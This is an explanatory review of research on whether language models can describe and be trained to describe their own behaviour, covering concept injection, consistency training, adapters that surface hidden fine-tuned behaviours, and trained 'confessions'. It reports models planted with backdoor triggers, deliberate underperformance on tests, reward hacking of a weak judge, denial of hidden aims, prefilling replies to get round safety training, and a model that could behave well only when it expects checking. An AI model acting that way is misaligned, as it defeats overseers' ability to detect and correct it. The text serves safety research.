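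Neurofeedback experiments raise the same issue for a model's control of its internal states. In the human version, a person lies in a brain scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen grow, without knowing which pattern of brain activity enlarges it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this by showing a model sentences with labels derived from its activations and asking it to write a sentence that would get a given label. Aoki and colleagues point out that if the examples for one label all describe kind acts, the model can succeed just by writing about kindness.

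This is why Aoki and colleagues had their models repeat one fixed sentence while trying, over 50 turns, to raise a score based on the models' activations. In some sessions the score rewarded activations typical of positive film reviews, in others it rewarded negative ones, and in the rest it was random. With sentences from film reviews, activations at the middle layer drifted towards the positive in all three conditions, so the drift was not a response to the score. The differences between conditions were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

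The result casts doubt on earlier claims of control, but it is weaker evidence about whether models can report their states. The models had to discover an unknown rule from 50 numbers. They also always chose the most likely token, so their activations could vary only as the conversation grew, which left them little chance to explore. Lindsey found that Claude models, while copying an unrelated sentence, represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. But the instruction named aquariums, so an outsider who read the prompt could have predicted the change.

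### From injected concepts to ordinary answers

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the injected vector was three to six times as long as the activation it altered. Models encounter nothing like this in normal use, so Lindsey suggests that any mechanism for detecting injections must have developed for some other purpose. Models also need to be told what to look for. When Lindsey injected concepts and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 gave an answer suggestive of introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

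One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use because it involves writing part of a model's reply for it. Developers and users can do this too, and it is a common way to get round a model's safety training. Lindsey asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, wrote in an unrelated word such as "bread" as their answer, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for bread while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting the vector for a different word, or injecting bread after the reply, didn't have this effect. Opus 4.1 therefore seems to judge whether it meant to say a word by checking the word against its earlier activations.

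Even here, the model's account goes beyond what it could have checked. Opus had some access to what it had been about to say, but after accepting "bread", it made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, just as people make up reasons for their choice of stockings.

None of these experiments tests whether a model describes its ordinary processing accurately. When Haiku added 36 and 59, nothing unusual happened inside it, so an ability to detect unusual states would not have helped it describe its method. It would have needed access to a routine calculation. A model could therefore detect every injection and still wrongly claim that it carried the 1 when adding.

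## Training models to agree with their own descriptions

Developers can use the consistency function φ to train a model as well as to test it. If a model's description doesn't fit its behaviour, training can change either one. For example, the model that claimed to ignore users' suggestions adopted 7 out of 20. Developers could train it to report that it adopts about one in three, or to ignore suggestions as it claims to. Either would raise its mean φ from −0.35 to 0. Training it to say that it adopts every suggestion, and to adopt every one, would also raise its mean φ to 0.

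Pres and colleagues call changing the description "self-description" and changing the behaviour "self-alignment". In one proposal that combines the two, a model writes a prompt that it expects would make it break a given rule, and testers run the prompt on the same model. If the model breaks the rule, it has correctly described a weakness, and developers can train it to refuse that prompt. Without such training, changing a model's description of itself may not change its behaviour. When Weckauff and colleagues changed a model's rating of its own misalignment, the model's rate of harmful replies barely changed.

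### Three objectives

Rewarding φ alone would let a model forget everything else it had learned, so Pres and colleagues offer three ways to combine φ with an ordinary training objective, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which is higher when the model performs well on its normal tasks.

A hard constraint considers only models that are perfectly consistent, and picks the best of them:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi] = 0$$

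A penalty term lets the model be inconsistent at a price, which the developer sets with the number λ:

$$\max_\theta \; \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]\right]$$

With λ = 2, the false denial above would cost the model 0.7.

Projection finds the consistent pattern of outputs, $q$, that is closest to what the model already does, and moves the model towards it:

$$\max_\theta \; \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\right]$$

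Here $Q$ is the set of consistent patterns and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from one of them. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would push the model away from consistency. The accompanying text describes the opposite.)

The usual training methods cannot enforce a hard constraint, because they need a score that changes gradually with the parameters. Developers can instead apply the constraint when the model is in use, by discarding inconsistent answers. They can implement the penalty through reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward. In practice, developers most often use a simplified form of projection. They have the model produce many candidate outputs, filter for the consistent ones, and fine-tune the model on those. Pres and colleagues count both Plunkett's training on accurate reports and Li's trained explainers as examples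 of this approach.

### The moving target

Training a model to change its self-description to match its behaviour can also change the behaviour against which the description is judged. Li lists this difficulty among the main open problems.

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, with and without a user's opinion, and the model switches to the user's option on 350 of them. The correct report is "I switch 35% of the time", and the tester fine-tunes the model until it gives that report. Suppose the training also makes the model less likely to follow suggestions, so that it now switches on only 100 questions. The model now reports the rate it had before training, which is false because its rate has fallen to 10%.

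| | Actual rate | Reported rate | Mean squared error of the report | Error of a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 35% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| After training | 10% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The report's error fell because a model that rarely switches is easier to predict, even from a wrong report. A tester who looked only at the error would mistakenly think the report had improved.

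According to Li, developers can measure the behaviour again continuously during training, measure it again at intervals, or keep the old labels and hope that little has changed. Here a new measurement would give a label of 10%, but training on that label could shift the behaviour again. The process settles only if the shifts get smaller. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training Llama on a record of its own behaviour shifted the tendency it was learning to report by 27 percentage points.

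Another solution is to separate the reporter from the model it describes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an "honest" persona in an adapter that is switched off while the model does its normal work, so training the adapter cannot alter that work. As with Li's explainers, the network that writes the report differs slightly from the one that did the work.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

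Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used an adapter of this kind to make models describe their own fine-tuning, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a base model, each with a hidden topic that it brought up only after a trigger. For instance, one version of Qwen3-8B worked basketball into its answers only if the user's message began with a "SEP code" starting with 432.

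They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter attached, each version had to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" The other 100 versions served as the test. In a second experiment, each version had learned from 100 news stories that elaborated on one invented headline without stating it, and had to produce the headline. A language model scored the answers out of 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

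| | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The high scores cannot come from guessing from the prompt. Every version received the same question and the same adapter, so any difference between their answers had to come from their parameters. But each adapter learned only one narrow kind of report and did little better on the other task than no adapter.

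It is less clear that the models examined anything. Goel and colleagues point out that a model may be able to name a hidden topic just by setting off a variant of the hidden behaviour. An adapter that made each model bring up its hidden topic would score well. Their results on triggers fit this explanation, since setting off the behaviour would reveal the topic but not the three-digit code that triggers it. When they trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test versions of each of five base models.

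They suggest that triggers may be harder to recover. A program can check a password against a scrambled copy without containing the password, so someone who reads the program can see what the password unlocks but not what it is. They also don't know whether the adapter works from the changed weights or from the activations those weights produce.

Another model identified the topics about as well as the adapter after seeing the answers to 20 ordinary questions, each with the trigger attached. Without the trigger, the same procedure scored only 1.38. The adapter's practical advantage is that nobody has to find the trigger first.

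### Introspection Adapters

In April 2026, *Introspection Adapters* extended this design to larger models and a wider range of behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of models in eight categories, including models that played down fire risks, introduced spelling mistakes when asked to correct them, or answered maths questions properly only when given a password. They trained one adapter to make all these models describe what they had learned. They then trained it on pairs of reports to prefer the accurate report in each pair.

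In tests on models held out from training, the adapter worked better on larger models. With it, Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters described their planted behaviour correctly 37.7% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 77.3% of the time. Without the adapter, the rate was below 10% at every size.

A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting one country's interests, and to deny them. With the adapter's help, an AI investigator allowed ten guesses found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter was worse at reporting behaviours that the base model had before adapter training. For two such behaviours, the rate of correct reports was 8% and 10%, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after adapter training. This matters for self-description because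 users mostly want to know about the model they already have.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When applied to a model with none of the trained behaviours, it tends to describe one anyway. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported some form of this behaviour in 33.0% of their replies, but comparable models without it reported it in 15.8%. If one model in ten deliberately underperformed, one such report would raise the probability that the model producing it does so from 10% to only about 19%.

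Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies was right. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into its English. It succeeded on none for a model that switched to French entirely, and almost every reply confidently described some other behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of replies named a wrong behaviour. Changing only the settings used to fine-tune the model with French phrases cut the success rate from 100% to 10%.

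The reports seem to combine access to the model's own knowledge with guesses learned in training. Some information must come from the model under test, because the adapter is the same every time. Even adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a fixed vector cannot contain facts about any particular model. The researchers conclude that the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have. But when the evidence is weak, the reports reflect the adapter's training data instead. Adding 100 harmless role-playing models to the training set cut the adapter's detection of misaligned behaviour on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, probably because it biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. The researchers do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder's sense.

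Kutsyk and Zieliński proposed a replacement that requires the model's fine-tuning data. They compare the model's activations on those data with its activations on neutral prompts to find a direction for the learned behaviour. They then train a reporting adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. False reports fell to 29%, and average success rose from 39% to 66%.

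The researchers also tested the model that switches to French at five stages of its training. It almost never reported the behaviour before learning it, but its success rate jumped above 50% afterwards. The training data were the same throughout, so this shows that the adapter does more than repeat them. The result is weaker evidence that the model detected the behaviour in itself, because the researchers located the relevant direction and trained the adapter to activate it.

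Their models still made up the conditions that triggered a behavior. One correctly reported that it switched to French, but said it did so when greeted in Spanish, when the real trigger was a rare code. Similarly, some models would answer harmful requests in a cipher, and the earlier adapter detected that they would answer such requests but never mentioned the cipher. The condition is often the important part for a user. If a model gives harmful advice only when someone asks about fish, "I give harmful advice" is false of it on nearly every input.

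### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on its individual answers. When a system message asks for it, the model follows its answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. During training, the confession earns a separate reward based only on its honesty. Admitting to a violation never lowers the reward for the answer, so the model has no direct incentive to hide it.

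In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more reward. A false denial afterwards might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily admit the trick, and the judge can easily verify it once the model has pointed it out, so an honest confession earns more than a denial.

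OpenAI tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of a set length, and it learned to add "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Its answers fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these still became more accurate, until the model confessed in nearly every case where it had failed.

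A critic on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts that the argument probably holds today but doubts it will hold for long. An admission is easy to check, but a model's claim that nothing is wrong is as hard to check as the original answer. A model that could predict which lies would succeed would have no reason to confess. The counting experiment doesn't address this problem, because anyone can verify a word count.

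There is also no evidence yet that confessions depend on anything beyond the visible conversation. The model can see the whole conversation when it confesses, so it or any other model could find a wrong word count by rereading. Barak and colleagues note that the confessing model can also draw on its earlier activations. They propose comparing its confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's, but had not done so when they wrote in January 2026.

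Their other results suggest that the model is better at admitting what it did than at saying why. In one test, it had a motive to answer badly, because a high score would prevent its release. After training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't give that motive. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

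### Can consistency training backfire?

Vague or over-cautious answers score well on φ, so rewarding φ alone would encourage them. Pres and colleagues suggest also rewarding helpfulness and specificity, and limiting how far training can move the model, but they test neither remedy. *Introspection Adapters* provides a partial test. Its second stage gave statements such as "I try to be helpful" only 3 or 4 points out of 10 and never used them as the preferred report. That stage made correct reports more common, but the adapter still produced many specific claims that were false.

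Judges may also reward explanations that merely sound right. Pres and colleagues accept that training on human judgements of consistency would inherit the known faults of human feedback, and advise using such judgements sparingly. Language models are not a safe substitute for human judges. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, a model selected reports that it judged to be correct descriptions of a general tendency, such as telling falsehoods, rather than of particular training examples. Independent raters agreed with only about 30% of these selections. Using them as a reward would have reinforced many reports that did not meet the criteria.

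Training for consistency can also make a model's faults more stable. Africa and Mani (2026, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*) fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. One method, activation consistency training, teaches a model to process a prompt containing a biasing cue the same way it processes the prompt without the cue.

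| Planted fault | Share of runs in which the fault became rarer, all methods | Average change with activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in tests | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Relying on misleading cues in reviews | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that training reinforces whatever a model does reliably. Their sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong sums with much the same praise each time, while the models that exploited loopholes did so in many different ways. The methods use a model's own outputs as the standard, so a fault that appears in most outputs becomes part of that standard. Retraining models on their own answers without selecting the consistent ones also reduced loophole exploits, but did not increase sycophancy. Selection therefore seems to cause the increase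 in sycophancy, but not most of the improvement elsewhere.

Consistency training may be less dangerous for finished chatbots. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pre-trained before the fault was planted, but barely changed it in the versions trained to follow instructions. However, scores on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from nearly zero to 0.113 on average.

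None of these models had to describe itself, so the study tests instance-level consistency, not self-consistency in Li's sense. The same could happen when developers train behaviour to fit a description, because a model that admits to sycophancy already satisfies φ. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for faults again afterwards.

The most speculative objection is that a model might learn enough about itself to recognise when it is being tested. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a single internal picture of "what I tend to do" would be more compact than thousands of separate matches between descriptions and behaviour. If a model with such a picture had bad aims, it could behave well and describe itself favourably whenever it expected someone to check.

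They reply that models which reliably describe themselves should be easier to oversee. Such a model might report an intention to deceive, and deception becomes harder to maintain as the model's descriptions of itself have to fit more situations. They still want separate tests for deception and for whether a model knows it is being evaluated.

The reply works only if the descriptions are honest, which φ cannot guarantee because it compares descriptions with behaviour only on inputs that testers choose. A model that recognised those inputs could make its descriptions match its behaviour perfectly on them. Pres and colleagues report no experiment on whether consistency training produces such a self-model or makes deception harder. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models either, but they expect deception to be a coherent fault like sycophancy, the kind that consistency training made worse.

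Some evidence supports the more modest claim that trained reports help people find hidden behaviour, because the adapters did so in models trained to deny it. Hidden aims have been harder to find. One model in the *Introspection Adapters* study had learned 52 habits that exploit biases in the systems that score models during training. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get a high score.
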